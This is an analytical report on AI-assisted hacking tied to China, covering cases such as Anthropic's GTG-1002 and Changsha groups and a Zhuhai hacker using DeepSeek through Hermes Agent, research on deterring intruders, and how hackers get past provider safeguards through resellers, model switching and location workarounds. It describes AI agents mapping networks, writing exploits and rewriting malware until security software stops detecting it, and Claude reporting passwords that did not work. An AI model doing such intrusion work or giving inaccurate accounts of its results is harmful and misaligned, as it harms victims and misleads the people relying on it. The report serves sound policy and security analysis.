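虎嗅网's *AI黑客大行其道，AV女优都转码了* (2026) puts the total at about 68,000 records. The attacker mainly used Artex, the freely available attack agent, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its model. He also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run other companies' models. CrowdStrike's report appeared one day after Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The report shows how quickly a known case can appear, but it doesn't refute him outright, because DeepSeek's model did most of the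 work.

The attacker gave himself away by leaving a directory on his server open to anyone. 虎嗅网's *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (2026) reports that the researchers found his Artex settings and his conversations with the coding agent there. He had asked where people usually sell leaked Korean data. He had also asked for help adding his results with Artex to a résumé for a job as a security researcher, and had supplied his name, age, school and contact details. The two articles differ on whether he is a graduate or still a student. Somebody could in principle have planted the files, but a résumé would be a strange thing to invent, and the mistakes fit a beginner with capable tools but poor judgement.

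Artex also raises the question of who counts as a supplier. Its author stopped publishing the code on 8 October because of the misuse, but by then there were hundreds of public copies and a Korean-language version. Under the 2011 interpretation, supplying a specialised intrusion tool to 20 people is "serious", and supplying it to 100 is enough for the higher sentencing bracket. A prosecutor would have to show that Artex is such a tool, but testers use it with their clients' permission, and its author could say that he built it for them. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to prove that he knew a particular user was committing a crime, which is difficult when strangers download the code.

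### What gave them away

The trail began with a ransom address in the Hangzhou case, an advertisement in the Kaohsiung case and an unprotected folder in the Korean case. None of the accounts mentions a model provider noticing the attack. AI helped these people break in, but they still had to turn the stolen data into money, which exposed them to strangers, payment systems and the police.

This gives some reason for optimism about private criminals, who usually have to sell or demand something. There is less reason for optimism about spies, because an employee who passes stolen files to his own government doesn't need to advertise them.

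AI also creates evidence, because a hacker who works through an agent may leave a complete written account of what he wanted and why, whereas a traditional hacker leaves a few commands in a log. TrendAI, a security company, obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking hacker who used Google's Gemini coding agent for a month in spring 2026. He had typed his intentions in everyday Russian while the agent ran a small network of hijacked computers at a dental practice. However, careful hackers will learn to delete such files, and the cases in the news involve hackers who didn't.

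Chinese police publicity shows little sign of AI-assisted hacking in ordinary prosecutions. 央视新闻's *公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (2026) lists ten hacking cases from the Ministry of Public Security, involving 79 suspects. They include rigged fuel pumps, falsified emissions tests, hospital appointments bought up by scripts and one ransomware attack. The article doesn't name AI as the hacker's tool in any of them. In one case, a gang of nine broke into a company's AI servers, stole the access keys and resold them. Such sales feed the illegal market where other hackers can get a model without showing an identity card. All the suspects were still awaiting trial.

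Two American cases with no mention of AI give an idea of the sentences for comparable attacks. A Massachusetts judge sentenced a 20-year-old former student to four years in prison for hacking and extorting two companies, and ordered him to pay $14 million in restitution (U.S. Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*). Two cybersecurity professionals also got four years each for ransomware attacks in 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*). Like the Hangzhou gang, they already had legitimate careers, which are supposed to keep skilled people out of crime.

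### Experiments on intruders

Cases like these can't show whether punishment deters people, because they leave out everyone who considered hacking and decided against it. A few researchers have found better ways to measure deterrence.

David Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers on an American university's network solely for strangers to break into. Once an intruder was inside, some of the computers displayed a warning that the access was illegal, that the owners were monitoring it and that the intruder could face prosecution. The others displayed no warning. Each intruder got one kind of computer or the other at random, so any later difference in behaviour was probably due to the warning.

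The team ran the experiment twice, with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions the first time, and 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions the second. The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which an offender still commits the crime but limits its extent. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker if the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because a faster computer was more useful to the intruder.

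Later experiments tested whether warnings changed what intruders did. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found that a notice about surveillance made intruders less likely to type any commands during first visits that lasted at least 50 seconds. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) found that a warning reduced commands among intruders with limited rights on the machine, but not among those with full control.

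These are the best-designed studies in the field, and their results on threats of punishment are fairly discouraging. Shortening an intruder's visit helps somewhat if he needs time to explore, but he can copy a password file in seconds. The warning also had the least effect on the people who could do the most damage. The experiments tested only a threat, and the intruders may have correctly judged the actual risk of arrest to be tiny.

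### What happened when countries changed their laws

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang (2017), examines real enforcement of the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The convention requires members to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate it. Countries began to enforce it at different times, so the researchers could compare how attacks changed in countries that had started and in those that had not. They used records of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding, for 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

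Enforcement reduced the attacks by at least 11.8%, so a country that would have suffered 1,000 attacks suffered about 880 at most. The reduction did not appear in countries that enforced the convention but opted out of parts of its international cooperation. This suggests that a ban does little to reduce attacks if the police can't get help from abroad.

The study also found that attacks shifted to other countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the roughly 120 attacks a member country avoids hit a country outside the convention instead. The member country would see 120 fewer attacks, but the world would see only 70 fewer. An earlier study by Ivan Png, Chen-Yu Wang and Qiu-Hong Wang (2008) found limited evidence that enforcement deterred attackers at home and much stronger evidence that American enforcement was followed by more attacks from other countries.

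Hui and colleagues could not randomly assign countries to the convention, and governments that join may also be improving their security in other ways. But better security alone does not easily explain the difference between full members and those that joined with reservations.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Customers can use them to knock a school's website or an opponent in an online game offline. Many customers are young and have little technical skill, which makes them a useful comparison for people who rely on AI to hack.

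*Booting the Booters*, by Ben Collier and colleagues (2019), compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Sudden drops after a raid show up in such data, but Hui's co-operation effect would not. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by a larger team led by Anh Vu and including several of the same members, studied the international campaign that began in December 2022.

| Action | Effect on attacks |
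|---|---|
| Publicised court cases | No consistent effect |
| Closure of a single booter | Significant but brief reduction |
| Closure of the booter market on the site HackForums, 2016 | Reduction for 13 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Down by about a third for at least 10 weeks |
| First wave of international seizures, December 2022 | Down by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most |
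| Second wave, 2023 | Minimal |

The first row matters most for criminal law. Judges often justify a severe sentence by saying it will deter others, but these potential offenders did not respond consistently to well-publicised sentences. This fits Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime in general, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which concluded that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

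More than half of the booter sites seized in the first wave of 2022 came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the revived sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, and some operators left the business. Customers moved to other sellers, so the seizures hurt individual businesses more than the total number of attacks suggests.

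Search advertising was one of the more promising measures and one of the cheapest. From December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought advertisements telling young people who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while they kept rising in the United States. The study compared two countries and was not an experiment, so the difference may have other causes.

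### What carries over to hacking with AI

None of these studies tested hackers who use AI. The finding that applies most easily to them is that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. That chance depends on whether anyone notices the attack, whether the police can identify the attacker, and whether a government then pursues him.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that victims notice half of Lin's attacks, and that the police could identify him in 40% of those and would pursue him in 90% of the cases where they identified him. His risk of being pursued for any one attack is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. If an agent lets him attack ten companies instead of one, his risk of being pursued at least once rises to about 86%, provided each attack exposes him separately. Automation can therefore make prolific offenders easier to catch. This would not help the police much if the agent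 also learned to leave fewer traces, or if Lin attacked ten companies in ten countries whose police don't share information.

Warning banners are poorly suited to deterring hacking by AI agents. They work on a person who reads them and worries about prison, but an agent may process the text without showing it to the person who gave it the task. A model might stop if its developer has trained it to respect such warnings, but it would stop because of that training, not the threat of prosecution.

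Seizures work best against services, but hackers also get AI through copies. The police can seize the website and customer list of a reseller of stolen access keys and frighten its customers, as they can with a booter, but nobody can seize every copy of Artex or GLM-5.3. AI also shortens the interruption when there is a server to seize. The hacker whom TrendAI studied used his agent to move the control server for his hijacked computers in six minutes. The instructions for running the whole operation fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes, so he could rebuild it almost anywhere.

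There is already evidence that hackers refused by one AI tool switch to another. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran attacks with DeepSeek after Western AI services had refused. The entry is a machine-written summary of other reports, so its details may be unreliable, but one would expect anyone with a choice of models to do the same.

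AI lets more inexperienced young people attempt real intrusions, and the booter studies suggest that such people respond to advertisements and sudden closures. Deterrence could therefore work better on these newcomers than on experienced criminals. The Japanese arrests are only weak evidence for this, since a teenager who has had no contact with the police may not think about prison at all.

### Whether identity rules help at home

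In the calculation above, China's identity rules raise the chance that the police can identify Lin once someone has noticed the attack. If identity records raised that chance from 20% to 40%, his risk per attack would double from 9% to 18%. The records would not help the delivery company notice the theft of its data any sooner.

The case of Liu, whom the police traced through home broadband after a victim complained, fits this. Police elsewhere can also trace a home connection through an internet company, so the case shows that Chinese police can identify a hacker, but not that Chinese rules make this much easier. Nobody has published a comparison of the share of reported intrusions that police solve in China and in a similar country without such strict rules, which would settle the question.

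China's police seem dissatisfied with the present system. On 31 January 2026 their ministry published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, and conceded in an explanation of the draft that pursuing individual cases can't stop the growth of online crime. Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the draft targets the trade in anonymous SIM cards and bank accounts. The existence of this trade shows that criminals can get round the identity rules.

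The draft would also forbid software that switches internet addresses to evade account checks, and would fine people who evade real-name registration up to 200,000 yuan. Anyone testing the security of an important system would have to tell the police five working days in advance. Nie reads the draft's ban on tools for evading supervision as covering virtual private networks and encrypted messaging, whatever the user's intentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) warns that the draft goes far beyond legitimate concerns about crime and threatens human rights.

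These objections are serious, and the rules would probably hinder skilled hackers only modestly. They would hinder a student who buys an anonymous SIM card more than someone who works through hijacked computers abroad, because the records would then lead to the computers' owners, who are victims themselves. Nie expects the legislature to pass the draft law by late 2027.

### Victims abroad

On paper, Chinese law gives a company in Lyon the same protection as one in Guangzhou. Under Article 6 of the Criminal Law, translated in UNODC's *China Criminal Law 1997* (1997), a crime counts as committed in China if either the act or its result takes place there. Lin would be typing in Guangdong, so a Chinese court could try him for hacking the French company.

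The published cases suggest that foreign victims get less attention in practice. The ministry named no foreign victims in its ten cases from November. In June, police campaigned against the Silver Fox malware, which mainly targets staff in companies and public institutions, especially those who handle money, according to *Chinese police bust cybercrime ring behind 'Silver Fox' Trojan virus* (Yang, 2026). The police choose these examples for a Chinese audience, so they may leave out cases they pursued that had foreign victims.

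The American press releases, like the Chinese cases, concern attacks on domestic victims, because police everywhere respond first to the people who complain to them. The two countries differ more in how they respond when a foreign government asks for help. China's Extradition Law forbids handing over Chinese citizens, so a foreign victim must rely on the Chinese authorities to prosecute the hacker at home or on the hacker to travel abroad. American prosecutors were able to reach Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who helped ransomware groups attack American companies, because he was in Rome. A court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. A hacker can avoid such a sentence by staying in a country that won't extradite him.

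If Chinese police pursued only one in ten of the foreign cases in which they could identify the hacker, Lin's risk in the earlier calculation would fall from 18% to 2%. He would have a strong reason to choose Lyon over Guangzhou, and strict enforcement at home would strengthen it. Hui and colleagues observed this displacement between countries, and their finding about reservations suggests that cooperation is the remedy.

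China has not joined the Council of Europe's convention. In October 2025 it signed the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, though CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* describes this as accession. The UN convention also sets out how countries share evidence, but it needs forty ratifications to take effect, and even then a government can be slow to answer a request. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) notes that China has also given its police ministry and other authorities the power to freeze the assets of foreigners whose attacks on Chinese networks have serious consequences.

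The Korean bank case is a good test of whether Chinese police will pursue a private hacker for attacks on foreigners. CrowdStrike's evidence points to a private person with no known link to the state, and the victims are ordinary banks. The suspect's own files contain a name and contact details, so if police don't charge him, difficulty identifying him is very unlikely to be the reason.

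## Hacking by Chinese users, as reported by AI companies

A company that hosts an AI model can notice a hacker using its model during an intrusion, whereas the police usually learn of the intrusion from the victim, after the damage is done. American providers have published accounts of such attacks for more than two years, and several concern hackers in China, where these companies don't offer their models.

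### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators discovered a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. They named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them, which Anthropic did not name.

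The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value as intelligence. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to search and copy a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

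That percentage describes the attacks themselves, which people had done a lot of work to prepare. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that humans built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thinks the same campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

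Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then the hackers had taken data from some victims and had apparently passed their access on to other teams. The bans stopped the hackers from using Claude but could not remove anyone from a network they had already entered.

Klein gave some of his reasons for blaming the Chinese state and said there was more that he couldn't disclose. He said the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones the Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The office hours prove little, since Singapore and Taipei share China's time zone. The overlap with earlier operations is better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. MITRE ATT&CK,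 a public catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

Outside experts complained mainly about what Anthropic had left out. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can check whether the same people attacked them. Anthropic published none, and Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations therefore couldn't tell whether they were among the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers used only standard techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated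 and how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have agreements with it. Nobody else can use them to test the attribution or the estimate of 80% to 90%, so outsiders still have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for both. Anthropic had some reason to publicise the case, which advertised the power of its model and the work of its investigators, but it also had to admit that its product had helped someone break into government agencies.

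Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude did the job better. The best American model had also done better than DeepSeek's in CAISI's tests that September. Other Chinese groups have since made an effort to hide their use of American models, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted attention.

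### The group in Changsha

Ten months later, Anthropic described a group, GTG-10007, that looked much less like a government office. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

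The group targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies, hospitals and government agencies. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It gained access to a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

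The group's stock of exploits may have been worth more than the data. Its agents examined the software of security products and network equipment around the clock, guessed where the flaws might be, and wrote and tested code until something worked. One of these processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though models often report flaws that aren't there. The group did find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them on its own test machines. It also built working exploits for several kinds of network equipment and tried to use exploits against such equipment in government organisations around the world.

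Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule, collecting public documents from websites including those of the American military and government. The group's software summarised and scored the documents in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic calls the whole operation espionage and notes that the collection matched the state's intelligence priorities, but it does not say that any state agency employed or paid the group. An ambitious student might build such a system to impress an employer or to sell it later.

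CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the exploit work to two undergraduates. Anthropic itself says only that two of the operators were undergraduates and doesn't give the size of the group. Until recently, investigators would have taken a steady supply of zero-days as a sign of a state service or a well-funded company, but Anthropic now warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

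### Attacks on victims in China

The Changsha group's agents scanned targets around the world, but the group made hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain how this fits with the records from Southeast Asia, which an automated process presumably retrieved. The group's hands-on intrusions in China are some evidence against the idea that strict domestic control protects domestic targets.

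By that reasoning, the group should have done the opposite. Like Lin, it probably faced less risk of arrest if it attacked companies abroad.

Several things could have outweighed the risk. The group could read the documents it stole and probably knew the software that Chinese companies use. Chinese personal data may have been easier for it to sell. Its members may also have thought that nobody was watching, and they would have been partly right, because they used a foreign provider, while a Chinese one would have had to report them if it noticed. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" but not whether these included the Chinese police, so the best evidence about a theft from Chinese students may be held by Anthropic in California.

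Strict rules for domestic providers can therefore give a domestic hacker a reason to use a foreign one. The identity checks and reporting duties that should make Lin nervous about a Chinese chatbot don't apply to the American one, whose provider may close his account but can't arrest him.

In fairness to the Chinese system, Anthropic saw only people whom the controls had failed to stop. Still, the case refutes the stronger claim that Chinese hackers leave Chinese companies alone, and it shows that a group can attack those companies for some time with a model that Chinese regulators don't supervise.

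### The campaign with DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

The third case involves a Chinese model. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, Guangdong province, who had attacked more than 460 targets. He used Hermes Agent, a free framework that lets a language model run commands on a computer, with DeepSeek as the model. He sent the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

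Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* overstated the AI agent's role by reporting that the hacker had used language models to compromise systems in Asia. He carried out all the confirmed break-ins himself, and the 460 targets include those he attacked by hand.

| Software attacked | Who carried out the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, for building AI applications | Agent | 84 installations found, one with a vulnerable version; no break-in |
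| n8n, for automating office tasks | Agent | About 40 servers probed, three with vulnerable versions; no break-in |
| Citrix NetScaler, for managing network access | Hacker | Data taken from three organisations |
| Marimo, a programming notebook | Hacker | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat servers and VPN equipment | Hacker | Attempts on 12 systems; no confirmed break-in |

The true totals may be higher, because he had deleted a list of further targets before the researchers arrived.

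In a session on 7 May, the agent first looked for Langflow installations and found that their settings blocked the attack. It judged the product a waste of time, compared ten other kinds of software and chose n8n, which had about 647,000 installations worldwide and 25,000 in China. It then sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers and narrowed them down to three, but a login requirement stopped it. The researchers recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first one.

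Unit 42 says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That seems too generous for checking the versions of about 40 servers, which an ordinary script can do. The agent's choice of a new target is more impressive, since a script wouldn't have switched from Langflow to something better. Unit 42 is right that the attack nearly succeeded, because the n8n servers had the flaws and were protected by the way their owners had set them up.

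Like the Changsha group, this hacker did not avoid Chinese targets. His agent searched Chinese servers indiscriminately, while he himself spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia and hid his address when he returned to that target. This suggests he was more careful with the foreign government than with companies at home, possibly because he cared more about it. Still, he evidently wasn't afraid to use an agent against Chinese companies.

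The researchers learned all this because the agent made a mistake. When the hacker told it to share some files, it exposed his whole home directory to the internet, including his passwords for AI services, his target lists and the records of its own sessions. He had otherwise been careful, emptying folders after use and limiting the storage of his conversations, so his use of DeepSeek might never have become public without that mistake.

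The case also allows a rare comparison of how OpenAI and DeepSeek responded to the same man. He reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through an intermediary and connected to DeepSeek directly. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that, after further attempts, it had disabled an account it believed was his. It disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings. Nobody has reported that DeepSeek refused him, closed his account or told the police. DeepSeek may have done some of this privately, but its model was still choosing targets for him in the recovered session.

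Unlike the American companies, DeepSeek had a reporting duty under the Interim Measures. Perhaps it never checked for misuse, or its systems misclassified the work as ordinary programming. Either way, the duty didn't protect the Chinese companies on his list.

According to the OECD's entry on what is evidently the same hacker, he turned to DeepSeek after Western services refused him. The original evidence for this is a little weaker. The surviving Claude Code records contain only connection tests, and the researchers found no conversations with OpenAI's coding tool. Unit 42 infers that the American safeguards led him to use DeepSeek, which is likely but not certain, since DeepSeek was also easy to reach from Zhuhai and he may simply have preferred it.

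### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft found

The earlier cases are more modest. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users had targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Their activity overlapped with that of groups already known to outside security firms. The hackers used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to fix their malware. They worked faster and wrote with better grammar, but OpenAI saw no sign that the model had given them new abilities. They also looked into automating their mass emails with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead.

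By 2026 some Chinese groups were delegating more of the work to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected China-linked hacker who used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The agents kept a running record of the targets' weak points and switched between tools without waiting for a person. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to help it write software faster, probably for managing a chain of relay devices that hide where its attacks come from. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google has since found another China-linked spying group that built its own AI-assisted tool for breaking into systems and working inside them.

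Google can see more than how its customers use Gemini, because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. In May, that helped it identify a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, though probably not with Gemini. An AI company without such a firm would have had little chance of finding the exploit. Google didn't link the criminals to China.

Microsoft's July 2026 report concerns Russia. It describes a campaign, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch, that used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data from guests and infect their devices. In September Anthropic reported that a Russian spying group had used the same method while running much of its work through Claude. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied email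 from at least eight organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security software recognised the group's malware, the group's agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it.

The Russian case is easier to believe than GTG-1002 because a second company had already described part of the method and Anthropic listed technical indicators. Anthropic listed none for the Changsha group, so Beaumont's complaint about the 2025 report still applies to that group.

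### The barriers between Chinese users and American models

Both the Chinese government and Anthropic restrict the use of Claude in China. The CAC can have foreign chatbots blocked if they don't follow its rules, and Anthropic's policy on supported regions excludes China, Russia and Iran. If an account appears to be in one of these countries or to resell access, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it. This exclusion is company policy. An American export order made it a legal duty for two models in June 2026, but the order lasted less than three weeks.

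The CAC maintains its barrier mainly to control what people in China read and write, while American companies maintain theirs to keep their technology from hostile governments and Chinese competitors. A hacker who gets round both escapes Chinese supervision and American location checks.

Intermediaries make this fairly easy. They hold many accounts, often under false names or with stolen payment cards or passwords, and sell access to people who can't open their own. According to the Google report, Chinese state-linked groups have used tools for opening accounts in bulk and for sharing them. One reseller's Claude account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. If Anthropic detects hacking by one of them and closes the account, the others lose access too, but Anthropic may never learn which customer was the hacker.

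The barriers probably increase demand for these intermediaries. A Chinese programmer who wants help with a website can't buy access to Claude legitimately, so he goes to the same seller as a hacker, and his harmless requests help to hide the hacker's. If Anthropic sold directly to verified Chinese customers, it would know more about them, though some would work for organisations it wants to exclude. Which policy would stop more hacking depends on how many hackers would be willing to verify their identity, and most presumably wouldn't.

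Anthropic says some Chinese users reach Claude unknowingly because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forward some of their customers' requests to it and present its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One job DeepSeek forwarded came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. According to Anthropic, the main purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Alibaba allegedly ran the largest such campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

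Anthropic competes with these companies, and the numbers come from Anthropic itself. But that week three American government agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. Even if the true numbers are several times smaller, barriers that let through millions of requests from large companies are unlikely to stop a few determined hackers.

A model's own safeguards seem to work better than barriers based on location. Anthropic found no hacking by outside groups on its Fable or Mythos models in the nine months covered by its September report, only on older or weaker ones. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. However, Fable had been open to the public for only about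 two of the nine months. Hackers may have needed more time, and the report wouldn't include misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

### Why the published cases can't be counted as a trend

The number of cases in these reports can't be used to tell whether Chinese hacking with AI is rising or falling, because the companies publish only some of the cases they detect, and they don't detect every case. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse.

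Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in China hack with AI. Twenty use a foreign provider that detects half of them and publishes every case it detects. The other 80 use Chinese models or run open-weight models themselves, and nobody reports on them. The public therefore hears of ten hackers. The table shows how that number could change with or without a domestic crackdown.

| Invented situation | Offenders using the foreign provider | Offenders using other models | Published cases | All offenders |
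|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Crackdown: 40 of the 80 give up | 20 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Crackdown: 40 give up and 10 move to the foreign provider | 30 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Crackdown: nobody gives up, but 10 move to the foreign provider | 30 | 70 | 15 | 100 |
| No crackdown: the foreign provider detects three quarters instead of half | 20 | 80 | 15 | 100 |
| No crackdown: half the foreign provider's offenders move to open models | 10 | 90 | 5 | 100 |

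A very successful crackdown might leave the published count at ten, or raise it to 15 because some of the remaining hackers have moved to a provider that publishes. The count also reaches 15 if the crackdown only moves hackers between providers, or if there is no crackdown and the foreign provider gets better at finding them. A falling count would not prove that a crackdown had worked either, since the count halves in the last row although nobody has stopped hacking.

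Real hackers are harder to sort than those in the table because many use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation that did so, and the Zhuhai hacker had set up tools for Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a suspected Chinese state campaign that used DeepSeek's model for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands. A provider that sees only a few harmless-looking fragments of such an attack may not recognise it.

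The hackers whom AI companies can't see may also be the most careful. In September 2026 Google reported that UNC6508, a China-linked group that spies on American academic, medical and military research institutions, had been running an open model in its victims' cloud accounts. Gizmodo explains that this let the group steal computing power without leaving the trail that a commercial model would. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) also mentions the reduced outside monitoring. If more state-linked hackers worked this way, AI companies would report fewer of them even if their hacking increased.

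The reports also come from American companies that look for America's adversaries. An American intelligence officer who used a model under a government contract would be a customer and wouldn't appear in a report on misuse. The large share of Chinese and Russian cases is therefore poor evidence of how much hacking each country does.

Counting attacks from the victims' side would avoid part of the problem, because a company can notice missing data whichever model the thief used. Security firms already work this way. In early 2026, for example, Cisco Talos found a Chinese-speaking crime group that used AI-written scripts and instructions to break into web servers, without needing a report from a model provider. But a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, and today's signs of AI use, such as long explanatory comments in the code, are easy to delete. To measure the effect of a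 Chinese crackdown, researchers would need to compare all intrusions by hackers in China before and after it, including those against foreign victims.

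## Supervised workplaces and hacking for the state

An AI company sees only the hackers who use its models. Employers can see others, because many people who know how to break into a network do it for a living, on somebody else's machines. That suggests a hopeful argument:

1. Staff are easy to catch if their employer logs their accounts and limits their tools.
2. People who are easy to catch do not hack privately.
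3. Supervised workplaces therefore reduce the offensive use of AI.

An employee hacks privately when they steal from their employer or break into someone else's network for their own profit. But some employers want their staff to break into networks, and some governments pay for it. Supervision helps these employers get more hacking done. So even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only for private hacking.

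Suppose that Lin has graduated and taken a job at a security firm in Chengdu.

### What supervision consists of

The firm gives Lin a laptop, an account in his own name and a list of approved AI tools. Chinese law requires the firm to keep its network logs for six months, and the multi-level protection scheme calls for operators of important systems to audit what individual users do. Nobody has to read Lin's prompts, but the firm may, because the Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process staff data when they need it to manage personnel under lawful workplace rules.

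Officials have restricted agent tools more directly. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing the AI agent OpenClaw on office devices. The notices also barred some staff from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network. The Taipei Times (2026) adds that several people had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, and that one source said the ban covered the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people who had seen or heard about the notices. By contrast, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published its security guidelines for OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from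 government computers and issues security guidelines*.

Companies set some of the limits on foreign models. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code in the office from 10 July 2026. It cited "back-door risks" in an internal notice quoted in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the notice. Researchers had just discovered hidden code that let Anthropic tell whether a user was in China or worked for a Chinese AI laboratory. Alibaba told employees to use its own tool, Qoder, instead, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool*. It had previously encouraged them to use both foreign and domestic tools, an AI specialist says in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*.

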